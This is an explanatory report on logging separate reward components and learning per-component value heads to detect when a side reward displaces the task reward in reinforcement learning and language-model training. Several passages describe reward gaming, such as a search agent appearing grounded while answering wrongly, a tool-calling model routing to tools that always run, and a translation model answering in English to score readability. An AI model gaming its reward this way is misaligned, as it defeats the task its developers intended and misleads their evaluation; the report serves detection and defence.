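# Monitoring Separate Reward Components to Detect a Dominant Side Reward

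## What a side reward is and when it dominates

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error which actions bring it the most reward. Engineers write the reward as a formula, which often adds up several terms. One term rewards the task the engineers care about, and the others reward things like smooth movement, short answers, progress toward a goal or visits to unfamiliar places. Training pushes the agent toward a high total regardless of which terms contribute to it, so an agent can score well on the extra terms while neglecting the task. Some developers therefore record each term separately during training, hoping to catch this failure while they can still correct it. Whether the records can reveal it depends on what it means for an extra term to dominate.

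### Reward, return and value

At each time step, the agent observes the state of its environment and picks an action according to its policy, the function that turns the agent's state into an action (Murphy, *Reinforcement Learning*, 2024). The environment then moves to a new state, and the agent receives a numerical reward. A run from a starting state to an end is called an episode, though some tasks never end.

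The return is the sum of the rewards that the agent collects from some point onward. Most algorithms shrink later rewards using a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, multiplying a reward k steps away by γᵏ. With γ = 0.95, a reward of 10 counts for 9.025 if it is two steps away and about 0.77 if it is fifty steps away.

A return is the reward an agent collects in one episode. The value of a state under a policy is the average discounted return of an agent that starts in that state and follows that policy. *Value Function Decomposition for Iterative Design of Reinforcement Learning Agents* (MacGlashan, Archer and colleagues, 2022) defines the Q-value as the expected discounted return of taking action a in state s and following the policy from then on. Nobody can compute Q-values exactly outside toy problems, so many algorithms train a neural network to estimate them and then shift the policy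 toward the actions with higher estimates.

### The weighted sum

The usual composite reward has the form

R = w₁R₁ + w₂R₂ + … + wₘRₘ

where each Rᵢ is a reward component and each wᵢ is a weight that the designer sets. The task reward is the component meant to pay for the intended task. Every other component is a side reward.

MacGlashan and colleagues divide the reward in Lunar Lander, a standard benchmark in which the agent must land a spacecraft on a pad, into nine components. One rewards a successful landing. Three are penalties, for crashing, firing the main engine and firing the side engines. The other five are shaping rewards, which guide the agent toward the goal before it reaches it. They reward staying upright, approaching the centre of the pad, keeping velocity low, touching down with the left leg and touching down with the right. The reward in Bipedal Walker, a simulated two-legged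 robot, has four components: a reward for forward progress, a penalty for falling, a penalty for actions and a shaping term against head movement.

Language-model training also uses the same format. *CONCUR* (2026) trains one model on mathematics, code, writing and a fourth kind of task. Each task has a primary component that measures success and a length reward that stays at its maximum up to a reference length and falls to zero at twice that length. All the declared weights are 1, and the length reward is conditional on the primary score.

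Components with equal weights can still differ in importance, because a term that is given at every step or has larger values contributes more to the total than a rare or small one. When components are added, a surplus in one also offsets a shortfall in any other, including the task reward. PyTorch's guide *Things to consider when debugging RL* suggests multiplying components instead of adding them when an agent favours one of them.

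### Why designers add side rewards

The task reward alone often gives an agent too little to learn from. If a soccer agent is rewarded only when it scores, it may play for a very long time before its first goal, and then it must work out which of thousands of earlier actions helped. In PyTorch's example, an intermediate reward for kicking the ball makes the agent more likely to discover scoring. Exploration bonuses, which reward novelty, serve a similar purpose.

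Designers add other side rewards because the task reward leaves out something they want. A robot arm can move a cube to its target with jerky motions that would damage real hardware, so Freitag, Åkesson and Haghir Chehreghani (2026), in *Decoupling Task and Behavior*, add terms that penalize jerk and effort. They write the whole reward as (1 − w) times a base part plus w times an auxiliary part. The base part includes shaping terms, which count as side rewards in this report because they can also displace the task.

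*What Broke & Why* (Verma, 2026), a self-published book about training language models on a small budget, describes a search agent that answers questions by querying a retrieval tool. When the agent was rewarded only for correct answers, its performance stopped improving before it matched a smaller published model. Verma attributed this to the reward, which gave no guidance on when to search or how to use the results. The next version of the reward had five components: correctness, a reward for answers grounded in the retrieved text, and penalties for the number of tool calls, redundant queries and malformed calls.

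### Collect or work

A small example shows how a side reward can dominate. An agent at a starting point can either collect or work. If it collects, it stays there, receives a side reward r, and then faces the same choice again. If it works, it enters a one-way corridor. Entering counts as the first step, and the third step gives the task reward of 10 and ends the episode. Both rewards have weight 1, and the discount factor is 0.95.

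Working is worth 10 × 0.95² = 9.025. Collecting forever is worth r + 0.95r + 0.95²r + …, a geometric series that sums to r / (1 − 0.95) = 20r. The two policies are worth the same when r = 9.025 / 20, or about 0.451. At r = 0.4 collecting is worth 8, so the best policy is to work, while at r = 0.5 it is worth 10, so the best policy is to stay at the starting point forever.

Collecting for n steps and then working is worth (1 − 0.95ⁿ) × 20r + 0.95ⁿ × 9.025. This is a weighted average of the values of the two pure plans, so it never beats the better one. As r rises past the crossing, the best policy therefore switches directly from doing the task at once to never doing it.

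The agent that collects forever has found the best policy for the reward its designer wrote. It can earn the side reward of 0.5 at every step but the task reward of 10 only once, so the side reward can dominate even though the designer may well have thought it harmless. How much the repetition matters depends on the discount factor γ. At γ = 0.99, working is worth 9.801 and collecting a side reward of r at every step is worth 100r, so the agent prefers collecting even when r is 0.1, a hundredth of the task reward. At γ = 0.9, r would have to exceed 0.81.

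*When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) describes how bonuses that repeat at every step can favour longer episodes or a delayed ending. A milestone bonus given only once cannot accumulate in this way, though it can still change which route the agent prefers.

*Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* (2024) recounts two cases from the 1990s. A simulated bicycle rider earned reward for moving toward a goal and learned to ride in small circles without reaching it. A soccer robot earned reward for touching the ball and learned to stand beside it and vibrate.

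### Added rewards that cannot take over

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, traced such failures to the form of the added reward and identified a form that avoids them. The designer assigns each state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, and adds a reward of γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) for every move from s to s′. In the return for any path, the intermediate potentials cancel, leaving only the terms for the start and end. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) states that, if the potential is bounded, the shaping adds the same constant to the return of every policy from a given starting state. The best policy therefore stays the same. Single steps around a loop may still earn a positive shaping reward, but the shaping gives looping no advantage over the agent's alternatives.

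Suppose the collect-or-work agent's starting point has a potential of −10 and every other state has a potential of 0. Staying put now earns 0.95 × (−10) + 10 = 0.5 per step, the same bonus that kept the agent there before, but entering the corridor earns 10 immediately. Collecting forever is still worth 10, but working is now worth 10 + 9.025 = 19.025, so the agent works.

*Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance* (2026) gives a comparable calculation for navigation on a grid. If a bonus rewards getting closer to the goal but doesn't penalise moving away, an agent can keep collecting it by moving back and forth between two neighbouring cells. Each lap takes six steps and yields at most about 0.118, so repeating it forever gives a discounted total of about 2.0 at γ = 0.99. With potential-based shaping, a lap yields at most about 0.06.

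According to *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, any added reward without this form may cause a worse policy to earn the most reward, unless the designer knows more about the environment. The safe form is also no use for many side rewards in practical systems, such as an energy penalty or a length reward, because they are meant to change which policy is best. Designers who use these rewards have to accept some risk that they will change more than intended.

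### Side rewards that win during learning

In the collect-or-work example, the side reward dominates because collecting earns more reward than working. A side reward can also dominate when the best policy does the task, if the agent settles into an easier behaviour before it finds that policy. One of PyTorch's debugging questions covers this case, where one reward component is easier to optimise than the rest and the agent sticks with the behaviour that earns it.

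Penalties easily become dominant because an agent can often avoid them by doing nothing. In a version of Bipedal Walker with obstacles, an untrained agent is far more likely to fall than to walk forward. MacGlashan and colleagues found that early in training the penalty for falling could leave the agent standing still. Their agents learned good policies with more training, so the penalty's dominance was temporary in this case.

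Freitag and colleagues describe the same trap in robotics, where a robot can minimise its energy use by staying still. On four manipulation tasks from ManiSkill3, a robotics benchmark, agents trained on the full reward from the start, with a weight of 0.25 on the auxiliary part, succeeded 62.1% of the time. Agents trained first on the base part alone, and then on the same full reward, succeeded 97.6% of the time. Their average total reward was also higher, at 0.349 against 0.282. The experiments used only three random seeds, but they show that the agents trained on the full reward from the start had got stuck earning less total reward than they could have.

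Language models similarly favor rewards that are easy to get. *TIER* (2026), a study of models that call software tools, removed the reward component that checked how a call was written and kept the one that rewarded calls for running without error. The model learned to send most queries to a few "safe" tools that reliably ran, collecting the execution reward while giving wrong answers.

Verma's search agent, trained on a five-component reward, is the clearest case. Its average exact-match accuracy on held-out questions fell from about 26.8% at step 500 of training to about 19.9% at step 1,000. By then the training score had risen to about 0.50, about 88% of answers counted as grounded, and the agent was making about one query per question. Verma's explanation is that appearing to search carefully was easier than answering correctly, and the total reward credited that appearance even when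 the answer was wrong. The drop in accuracy and the rise in training score were measured, but the explanation is plausible rather than proven because the evidence comes from one author's training runs and the experiments meant to isolate individual components were still incomplete.

### What "dominant" can mean

Writers use "dominate" in more than one sense. In PyTorch's warning that rewards on a much larger scale will dominate smaller ones, the word refers to size. When MacGlashan and colleagues write that one component dominates another in decision-making, they mean its effect on what the agent does. Three senses of the word need separate names.

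A side reward can make up the largest share of the measured return. A component return is the sum of one component's rewards over an episode. A component's share is the absolute value of its weighted amount, divided by the sum of these absolute values across all components. Using absolute values keeps penalties and bonuses from cancelling out.

A side reward can make up the largest share of the predicted value. A component's value is the expected discounted sum of its future rewards under the joint policy, which is the policy the agent follows, trained on the sum of all components. A side reward's share of this value can differ greatly from its share of the undiscounted return. Suppose an agent earns a side reward of 0.1 on each of a hundred steps and a task reward of 10 on the next step. Without discounting, each component returns 10 over the episode. With γ = 0.95, the side reward is worth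 about 1.99 at the first step and the task reward about 0.06, so the side reward makes up 97% of the value. Ten steps before the task reward arrives, the side reward's share has fallen to about 12%, although the agent's behaviour hasn't changed.

Or a side reward can decide what the agent chooses. Take a state with two actions, A and B, and these component values:

| Action | Task value | Side value | Total |
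|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| B | 9.8 | 0.3 | 10.1 |

The agent takes B, but without the side reward it would take A. The side reward is only 0.3 of B's total value of 10.1, or 3%, so a chart of shares would show the task reward as dominant. The side reward still changes the choice because the task values of A and B differ by only 0.2, and a choice depends on the differences between actions, however large the amounts they have in common.

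For the same reason, a side reward may make up a large share of the agent's reward without affecting its choice. In the potential-based version of collect-or-work, the working agent gets 10 of its 19.025 from the side reward, more than half, but it would go down the corridor even without it. MacGlashan and colleagues give the example of a component whose value is high for every available action. The agent receives nearly all of that value whatever it does, so the component hardly affects its choice.

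For a developer's purposes, a side reward dominates when it, rather than the task reward, determines what the agent does. A large share does not establish dominance, and neither does a single choice like the one between A and B. In that choice the agent gives up 2% of the task value, which may be the trade the designer intended when adding the side reward. The agent that collects forever gives up the whole task, and all three measures indicate dominance. The side reward makes up all of the return and all of the predicted value, and the agent would work on the task without it.

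There are three main views on what developers should track during training to notice a side reward taking over. One is that they should log the return from each reward component as the agent collects it. Another is that they should train a value network with a separate output, or value head, for each component and track the predictions. The third is that they should measure each component's influence, meaning how much the agent's choice would change if that component were removed from its value estimate.

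## The case for logging the return of each reward component

A training program has to compute every reward component before it can add them up, so logging component returns only requires saving those numbers. This adds very little overhead, needs no extra network and works with any learning algorithm, because the numbers come from the reward function and not from the learner. A component return also measures what the agent actually collected, whereas a value network can predict a component's future badly. The main statistical doubt is whether the average includes enough episodes.

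### What to record

At each step, the program multiplies each reward component by its weight and adds the result to a running total for that component. When the episode ends, it saves the totals and resets them. The developer averages the totals over a batch of episodes, calculates each component's share of the return, and plots the averages and shares against training time. The trend usually matters more than the level. If a side reward climbs from 10% to 60% of the return while the task return falls, the agent is probably pursuing it at the expense of the task. A side reward that has made up 60% of the return from the beginning may do so by design.

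The developer should also plot a success rate calculated independently of the reward formula, such as the fraction of episodes in which a robot's cube reached its target. RLinf's *Training Metrics*, the documentation of a reinforcement learning library, recommends the success rate per episode as the truest measure of task performance and warns that a reward divided by episode length is hard to interpret as a measure of performance. The extra curve can help reveal problems like that of Verma's search agent, whose training score rose while its accuracy on held-out questions fell.

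PyTorch recommends tracking the statistics of each reward component when an agent favours one of them, but says only that this "may also yield insight". Its remedies are to multiply the components, retune their weights, or shrink the weight of an auxiliary component as training goes on.

According to the guide, an exploration bonus should fall over time if the agent faces a single task and the novelty wears off, and ideally the task reward should start to rise as the bonus falls. If the bonus resets every episode, it may stay level or even grow, but the task reward should still rise. If the task reward doesn't rise, the two objectives may conflict, and the guide advises giving the task reward priority, either by phasing out the bonus or by training one policy on the bonus alone and using it to find varied starting points for a second policy that learns only from the task reward. If the bonus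 has dropped to zero and the agent has learned nothing, the guide suggests slowing down the module that measures novelty.

This practical advice is not backed by experiments, but following it requires a separate curve for each reward component. On a plot of total reward, a growing bonus combined with a flat task reward looks like progress.

### Choices that change the reading

It helps to log each reward component's return both with and without its weight. Developers need the weighted values to calculate each component's share of the total reward. For example, a penalty of one point per token comes to 200 points for a 200-token answer, but with a weight of 0.001 it reduces the reward by only 0.2. The unweighted values are useful if a developer lowers a weight during training, because the weighted curve then drops even when the agent behaves exactly as before.

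Discounting can matter even more, as in the earlier example of a hundred small side rewards followed by one large task reward. The discounted sum is closer to what most algorithms train the agent to maximise, but the undiscounted sum is easier to relate to what happened in the episode. Undiscounted sums can also misstate the contribution of potential-based shaping, because the shaping terms cancel only when discounted.

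Positive and negative rewards can cancel within a component's return. If a component gives +1 for each step toward a goal and −1 for each step away, an agent that paces back and forth has a component return of zero, as does an agent that never moves. Logging the component's positive and negative amounts separately distinguishes the two agents. Taking the absolute value of each component's return when calculating shares doesn't, because the amounts have already cancelled.

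Averages can also hide the difference between two kinds of episode. If an agent earns a task return of 10 and no side return in half its episodes, and a side return of 50 and no task return in the other half, its average task return is 5 and its average side return is 25. An agent that earned 5 and 25 in every episode would have the same averages. A histogram of episode returns shows the difference between the two agents.

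### The collect-or-work agent in the log

In the collect-or-work example, the best policy switches from working to collecting when the side reward r passes about 0.451. To log the returns of an agent that might collect forever, the developer has to cut episodes off, say after 100 steps, but training must not treat the cutoff as the end of the task.

Suppose r is 0.5 and, early in training, the agent at the starting point collects with probability p = 0.5. As training increases p, the undiscounted log changes as follows.

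| p | Side return | Task return | Side share | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 10 | 5% | 100% |
| 0.9 | 4.5 | 10 | 31% | 100% |
| 0.95 | 9.4 | 9.9 | 49% | 99% |
| 0.99 | 31.4 | 6.3 | 83% | 63% |
| 1 | 50 | 0 | 100% | 0% |

The total return rises from 10.5 to 50, so a developer who plotted only the total would see steady improvement. The separate curves show the side return growing from 0.5 to 4.5 before the success rate visibly changes.

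At r = 0.4, training pushes p down instead. The side return falls from 0.4 to zero, the task return stays at 10 and the agent succeeds every time. The logged returns differ clearly between the two sides of the crossing, but they don't show how close r is to it. Once the agent stops collecting, its side return is zero whether r is 0.1 or 0.44.

### Language models that learn from groups of answers

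Many developers train language models with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). The program samples a group of answers to the same prompt, scores each one and calculates its advantage:

advantage = (score − group mean) / group standard deviation

Training makes answers with positive advantages more likely and answers with negative advantages less likely. Swift's *GRPO*, the manual of a model-training toolkit, explains that comparing answers replaces the separate value model used by PPO, an older algorithm. Each answer is in effect an episode with a single reward at the end, so the return of each reward component is the answer's score on that component. Since there are no learned values, only these returns can be logged.

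Here are four answers to one prompt, scored for correctness and brevity.

| Answer | Correctness | Brevity | Total | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.1 | 1.1 | +1 |
| 3 | 1 | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| 4 | 1 | 0.1 | 1.1 | +1 |

Correctness supplies 1 of the mean reward of 1.05, or 95%. But all four answers are correct, so subtracting the group mean removes the correctness reward and leaves differences of −0.05 or +0.05 that come entirely from brevity. Dividing by the standard deviation of 0.05 gives advantages of −1 or +1. Cutting the brevity weight to a tenth would not change these advantages, because the standard deviation would shrink by the same factor.

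A large reward component can also have no effect on training. A post on Hugging Face's forum, *Huggingface trl GRPO loss is always zero*, includes a log line with an average format reward of 1.0 and an average hint reward of about 0.69. The format reward makes up 59% of the total, but if 1.0 is its maximum, every answer received the same format reward, so it had no effect on the advantages.

The designer may want the model to favour the shorter of several correct answers, but GRPO also trains it away from the longer ones, even when the extra length was useful. *DRPO* (2025) gives an example with three correct and three incorrect answers. Without a length penalty, each correct answer has an advantage of 1. The penalty lowers the correct answers' scores to 0.73, 0.6 and 0.2. The third answer's advantage then drops to about −0.17, so training discourages it even though it is correct.

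*Think Twice* (2026), the technical report on the Metis-1.6 model, calculates when a length reward starts to penalize correct answers. The model's reward was 1 for a correct answer no longer than the median correct answer, 0.5 for a longer correct answer and 0 for an incorrect one. If half the correct answers count as short, the group's mean reward is 0.75 times the fraction correct. Once more than two-thirds of the answers are correct, the mean exceeds 0.5, so every longer correct answer has a negative advantage. *Think Twice* fixes this by replacing the negative advantages of correct answers with zero.

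*Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026) describes the same problem in groups where, for example, 15 of 16 answers are correct. Its method sets the length penalty so that a top-scoring answer of average length keeps a non-negative advantage, though this can still fail when every answer is correct. Chang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *APR*, preferred DAPO, a variant of GRPO, for training with length penalties, partly because it leaves out groups whose answers are all correct.

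### Logging variation within groups

Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025), in *MO-GRPO*, derived a general formula for how closely each component tracks the advantage. For large groups, the correlation between component i and the advantage is

(σᵢ² + Xᵢ) / (σ σᵢ)

where σᵢ is the component's standard deviation within the group, σ is that of the total reward, and Xᵢ is the sum of the component's covariances with the other components. If the components are uncorrelated, this reduces to σᵢ/σ. For two such components with standard deviations of 1 and 5, the correlations are about 0.20 and 0.98. The components' means don't appear in the formula at all.

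A developer can therefore log the fraction of the total reward's within-group variance that each weighted component accounts for, (σᵢ² + Xᵢ)/σ². These fractions add up to 1. In the four-answer example, brevity's fraction is 1 and correctness's is 0, the opposite of the impression the means give.

Standard logs almost provide this. The documentation for a widely used training tool, Hugging Face's *GRPO Trainer*, lists a mean and a standard deviation for every reward function. But Swift specifies that its per-component figures cover all the answers in a batch, and that only the total's standard deviation is calculated group by group. Suppose a batch has one easy prompt with four correct answers and one hard prompt with four incorrect answers, and brevity again alternates between 0 and 0.1. Across the eight answers, correctness has a standard deviation of 0.5 and brevity 0.05, so correctness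 appears to vary ten times as much. But correctness doesn't vary at all within each group, so brevity again determines every advantage.

Covariances matter because components can cancel each other out. Suppose four answers score 1, 1, 0, 0 for correctness and 0, 0, 1, 0.98 for brevity. The totals are 1, 1, 1 and 0.98. The first three answers, one of them wrong, each get an advantage of about 0.58, and the fourth gets −1.73 because its total is 0.02 lower. When components offset each other, the group's standard deviation approaches zero, and dividing by it turns small differences into large advantages. *Question-Specific Knowledge Graphs for Efficient Visual Reasoning* (2026) identifies this as a cause of unstable training.

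### Normalising each component separately

*MO-GRPO* proposes a remedy of the same name, which divides each component's deviation from the group mean by that component's own standard deviation before adding the results. This prevents a component from gaining influence just by varying more. Ichihara and colleagues first tested the method on a simple choice among 50 actions with three rewards, whose noise had standard deviations of 10, 1 and 0.1. GRPO learned the two less variable rewards slowly or not at all, while MO-GRPO learned all three.

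They then trained three small language models to translate English into Japanese, with one reward for accuracy and another for readability. A separate model, GPT-4o-mini, compared the results with translations from the original models. These are the figures for Llama-3.2-3B:

| Training | Accuracy score | Readability score | Win rate against original model |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.65 | 0.67 | 50.0% |
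| GRPO | 0.60 | 0.90 | 35.6% |
| MO-GRPO | 0.66 | 0.69 | 68.8% |

The readability reward favoured text without difficult Japanese words, and the GRPO model learned to avoid them by answering in English. In a similar experiment with Chinese, 68.7% of the GRPO model's outputs weren't in Chinese, compared with 14.7% for the original model and 5.6% for MO-GRPO. Adding a large penalty for other languages directly to the reward also worked, reducing GRPO's figure to 1.2%.

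A high standard deviation can signal harm but does not prove it. With the larger Qwen2.5-7B, GRPO raised readability from 0.66 to 0.69 without lowering accuracy. Giving each reward equal influence can also stall learning. In an instruction-following test where the quality and length rewards conflicted, MO-GRPO barely changed Llama's scores on either. The comparisons used automatic judges and no human evaluation.

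Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) propose nearly the same method in *GDPO*, but also normalise across the whole batch. They were concerned that GRPO loses information. If one of two answers earns nothing, GRPO gives the other the same advantage whether it satisfies one reward or two. Before the batch normalisation, GDPO gives it twice as much advantage for satisfying both rewards as for satisfying one.

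When trained to call software tools, Qwen2.5-1.5B averaged 32.8% accuracy and 80.7% correct formatting over five runs with GDPO, against 30.2% and 76.3% with GRPO. In a mathematics experiment, DeepSeek-R1-1.5B trained for 500 steps with one reward for a correct answer and another for staying within 4,000 tokens. On AIME, a competition exam, its accuracy was 29.8% before training, 23.1% after GRPO and 29.4% after GDPO. The proportion of answers over the limit fell from 91.5% to 10.8% with GRPO and 6.5% with GDPO. On this exam, GDPO avoided nearly all of GRPO's loss of accuracy but didn't make the model more accurate than it was before training.

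In the logs from the mathematics runs, the length score reached its maximum within about 100 steps with both methods, while correctness dipped. Correctness recovered more fully with GDPO. With GRPO, it began to fall again after about 400 steps. The average length score was still nearly perfect then, which hid the fact that the longest answer in each batch had begun to grow sharply.

Lowering the weight of the length reward had little effect. With a 7B model, cutting it from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5 changed the proportion of over-length AIME answers by at most 0.4 percentage points under GRPO and 1.3 under GDPO. Giving the length reward only to correct answers worked better, raising GDPO's accuracy on AIME from 53.1% to 57.7%, while over-length answers increased from 0.2% to 12.3%.

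Separate normalisation doesn't change the four-answer example. Correctness doesn't vary, so it contributes nothing, and brevity still produces advantages of −1 and +1. In other groups, separate normalisation can give a side reward more influence than the designer intended. Suppose correctness is 1, 1, 0, 0 and brevity is again 0, 0.1, 0, 0.1. GRPO gives the long correct answer about +0.90 and the short incorrect one about −0.90. With separate normalisation and equal weights, both get 0, because brevity now counts as much as correctness. The designer can restore the priority of correctness by giving its normalised component more weight. Ichihara and colleagues acknowledge that equal weighting is a problem when objectives differ in importance, and *Don't Mix Rewards, Mix Policies* (2026) objects that the method still implicitly weights rewards that may conflict.

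A component also keeps its influence when its average nears the maximum. If 15 of 16 answers stay within a length limit, the remaining answer's normalised length score is −3.87, which is a strong penalty. *Learn What's Left, Not What's Mastered* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reduces each component's weight as its batch average approaches its maximum. In mathematics training, this improved correctness over GDPO in 12 of 15 comparisons, with one training run per configuration. A developer therefore needs each component's average, maximum and within-group variation to judge how much it still influences training.

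### Whether the log moves too late

Logged returns change only after the agent's behaviour has changed, which is the usual objection to logging them. The same is true of any record of past rewards, and it matters more when the task suffers quickly or the delay does more harm. In the collect-or-work example, the side share reached 31% before any visible loss of success. In the mathematics runs, the length score reached its maximum with about 400 steps still to go. A developer working in simulation can return to a saved copy of the agent and change the weights, but when training a physical robot, something may break before the developer can do this.

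Within-group variation can give an earlier warning, because the developer can measure it on the model's first batch of answers, before the first update. Ichihara and colleagues found that readability varied more than accuracy throughout the GRPO training of one of their Japanese translation models. verl-omni's *Training Metrics*, written for image-generation and similar models, recommends watching the average within-group standard deviation because it usually declines visibly before many groups stop providing any training signal. That decline indicates lost signal in the total reward, so a developer looking for a dominant side reward still needs the standard deviation of each component.

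The objection is strongest where behaviour could change abruptly. An agent that has stopped collecting produces the same log at r = 0.1 and r = 0.44, although only at r = 0.44 would a small increase in r make collecting the better plan. The log contains no estimate of the value of an untried plan, which is the main reason to consider learned component values as well.

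## The case for learning a separate value for each reward component

A component value predicts future return from one reward component, while a log of component returns covers only what the agent has already done. A developer can read the value in the middle of an episode or at a state saved weeks earlier, and a Q-value also covers actions the agent didn't take. These predictions can therefore reveal a side reward's influence while the agent still does its task, but the network that makes them may be wrong.

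### What values add to the log

In the collect-or-work example, the early logs for r = 0.5 and r = 0.4 look nearly the same, although the agent with r = 0.5 ends up collecting forever and the agent with r = 0.4 ends up working. Component Q-values distinguish these two cases. They also distinguish r = 0.1 from r = 0.44 once the agent has stopped collecting.

For an agent that always works, working at the starting point has a task value of 9.025 and no side value. Collecting once and then working has a side value of r and a task value of 0.95 × 9.025, or about 8.57. Collecting therefore gains r in side value and loses about 0.45 in task value. The table shows these differences (the value of collecting minus the value of working) for this agent and for one that collects with probability 0.5 each time it faces the choice.

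| Current policy | r | Side difference | Task difference | Total difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collects half the time | 0.5 | +0.95 | −0.86 | +0.09 |
| Collects half the time | 0.4 | +0.76 | −0.86 | −0.10 |
| Always works | 0.44 | +0.44 | −0.45 | −0.01 |
| Always works | 0.1 | +0.10 | −0.45 | −0.35 |

The agent that collects half the time still succeeds in every episode. But at r = 0.5 the total difference is already positive, so training will make collecting more likely, while at r = 0.4 training will make it less likely. For the agent that always works, the total difference shows how far r is from about 0.451, where the difference crosses zero.

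These values are exact, but a trained network has to estimate them. The difference is only 0.09 between two totals of about 9, so an error of 1% can reverse its sign. An agent that never collects gives the network no examples of collecting, so the estimate for that action may be little better than a guess. The comparison is reliable only if the agent keeps trying other actions occasionally.

A head's average prediction also depends on which states the agent visits. If the agent spends more time near a source of side reward, the average side value rises even if the value of each state stays the same. A developer can avoid this by saving a fixed set of states and evaluating the heads on it throughout training.

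### Why the component values add up

Let Qᵢ(s, a) be the agent's Q-value for component i alone, before weighting. The total Q-value under the same policy is the weighted sum of these component values:

Q(s, a) = E[Σₜ γᵗ R(sₜ, aₜ)]

= E[Σₜ γᵗ Σᵢ wᵢRᵢ(sₜ, aₜ)]

= Σᵢ wᵢ E[Σₜ γᵗ Rᵢ(sₜ, aₜ)]

= Σᵢ wᵢQᵢ(s, a)

The second line writes the reward as a weighted sum of its components. The third swaps the order of the sums and uses the linearity of expectation, which means that the average of a sum equals the sum of the averages, even when the components are strongly correlated.

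The proof requires all the expectations to be taken over the same future behaviour. Some update rules instead train each head to estimate value under a policy that maximises only that head's component, so the heads no longer sum to the agent's value.

The reward must also be a sum of components, but each component can be any function of the state and action. For example, a length reward that depends on whether the answer is correct is still one component. If a designer multiplies components instead of adding them, the identity does not apply to the factors.

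The component values don't include the weights, so a developer can change a weight and recompute the total without retraining the heads. For the agent that always works at r = 0.44, doubling the weight of the side reward changes the total difference from −0.01 to about +0.43, so collecting once would now be better than working. But these values are for an agent that goes back to work afterwards. Once training has adapted the policy to the new weight, the agent collects forever and its task value is zero, which the old heads did not predict. MacGlashan and colleagues list this as a limitation of their method.

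### Adding value heads to a learning algorithm

An actor-critic algorithm trains an actor, which chooses actions, alongside a critic, which estimates how valuable they are. MacGlashan and colleagues give a three-step recipe for adding component values to such an algorithm:

1. Give the critic one output for each reward component instead of a single output.
2. Train each output with the algorithm's usual update, replacing the total reward with the reward from that component.
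3. Add up the weighted outputs to recover the total Q-value, and use this total to improve the actor.

In a typical update, the agent takes action a in state s, receives the component reward rᵢ and arrives in state s′. The algorithm then moves Qᵢ(s, a) toward the target

yᵢ = rᵢ + γQᵢ(s′, a′)

where a′ is the next action under the joint policy. Every head uses the same a′, since each is supposed to predict what the agent will collect under the policy it actually follows.

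The actor still learns from the total, so the heads don't change the agent's objective. They make the critic's task harder, because it has to learn several predictions instead of one. MacGlashan and colleagues studied this effect using soft actor-critic (SAC), an algorithm that adds a bonus for randomness in the choice of actions so that the agent doesn't settle on one behaviour too early. Their version, SAC-D, treats this entropy bonus as another reward component and gives it its own head. The bonus is a side reward that comes from the learning algorithm, so a log of only the environment's reward components would omit it.

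SAC trains two critics and uses the lower prediction, because an actor trained to maximize predicted value will also favor actions whose value is overestimated. When each critic has a separate head for each reward component, taking the lower prediction for each component separately is too pessimistic. Suppose one critic predicts a task value of 8 and a side value of 1, while the other predicts 6 and 2.5. The componentwise minimums add up to 6 + 1 = 7, which is below both critics' totals of 9 and 8.5. SAC-D instead takes both predictions from the critic with the lower total, giving 6 and 2.5.

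The heads also share most of their network, so an update that improves one head's prediction may worsen another's. MacGlashan and colleagues address this with CAGrad, a method that *Conflict-Averse Gradient Descent for Multi-task Learning* (2021) introduced for networks that learn several tasks. Let gᵢ be the gradient of head i's error and g₀ the average gradient. In the notation of *Beyond Losses Reweighting* (2022), CAGrad chooses the update g that solves

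max over g of minᵢ ⟨gᵢ, g⟩, subject to ‖g − g₀‖ ≤ c‖g₀‖

The inner product ⟨gᵢ, g⟩ measures how quickly the update g reduces head i's error, so CAGrad favours the head that benefits least while staying near the average gradient. Suppose the network has one parameter and two heads, with gradients of 10 and −1. The average gradient is 4.5, which improves the first head and worsens the second. With c = 0.5, the value used for SAC-D, CAGrad's update can range from 2.25 to 6.75. It uses 2.25, which halves the damage to the second head compared with the average gradient.

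### What the heads cost

MacGlashan and colleagues compared these methods with ordinary SAC on Lunar Lander, two versions of Bipedal Walker and five other simulated robots. They trained each method ten times per environment with settings already published for SAC. The naive version, which followed the three-step recipe and added only the entropy head, performed significantly worse than SAC. SAC-D, which included the other two changes as well, scored slightly higher than SAC overall, but its results varied more.

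SAC-D with CAGrad clearly beat SAC on the version of Bipedal Walker with obstacles. MacGlashan and colleagues repeated the comparison with a different training schedule to rule out a difference in how the programs collected data as the cause, and the advantage remained after a million training steps. Learning several predictions may have helped the network form better internal features, but they did not claim that separate heads improve performance in general.

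The main failure occurred on Ant, a simulated four-legged robot, where SAC-D without CAGrad performed much worse than the other methods. Even an untrained Ant agent rarely ends an episode by failing, so the critic was trained on few examples of failure. When one did occur, the critic's heads made large errors that destabilised training. In a version of Ant where episodes never ended early, SAC-D and SAC performed much more similarly.

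MacGlashan and colleagues suggest that SAC may have been affected less because the reward components partly cancel in the total. Suppose an agent expects future rewards of 50 from forward movement and −30 from control costs. If the episode suddenly ends, a critic that predicts the total is off by 20, but separate heads are off by 50 and 30. The squared error is 400 for the total and 3,400 for the two heads together.

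CAGrad fixed the problem on Ant by giving less weight to components with large errors, but it was slow. On Bipedal Walker with obstacles, SAC ran 174 training steps per second, SAC-D ran 142 and SAC-D with CAGrad ran 26. The heads alone cut the speed by about 18%, while the full method took almost seven times as long per step as SAC. MacGlashan and colleagues solved CAGrad's optimisation problem at every step with a general-purpose optimiser, and expected that a faster one might reduce the slowdown.

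### Explaining a choice between two actions

The differences in the collect-or-work table are an example of a method from Juozapaitis, Koul and colleagues (2019), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Reward Decomposition*. For two actions a₁ and a₂, their reward difference explanation (RDX) lists the difference in each component's value. With the weights included, it is

Δᵢ = wᵢ[Qᵢ(s, a₁) − Qᵢ(s, a₂)]

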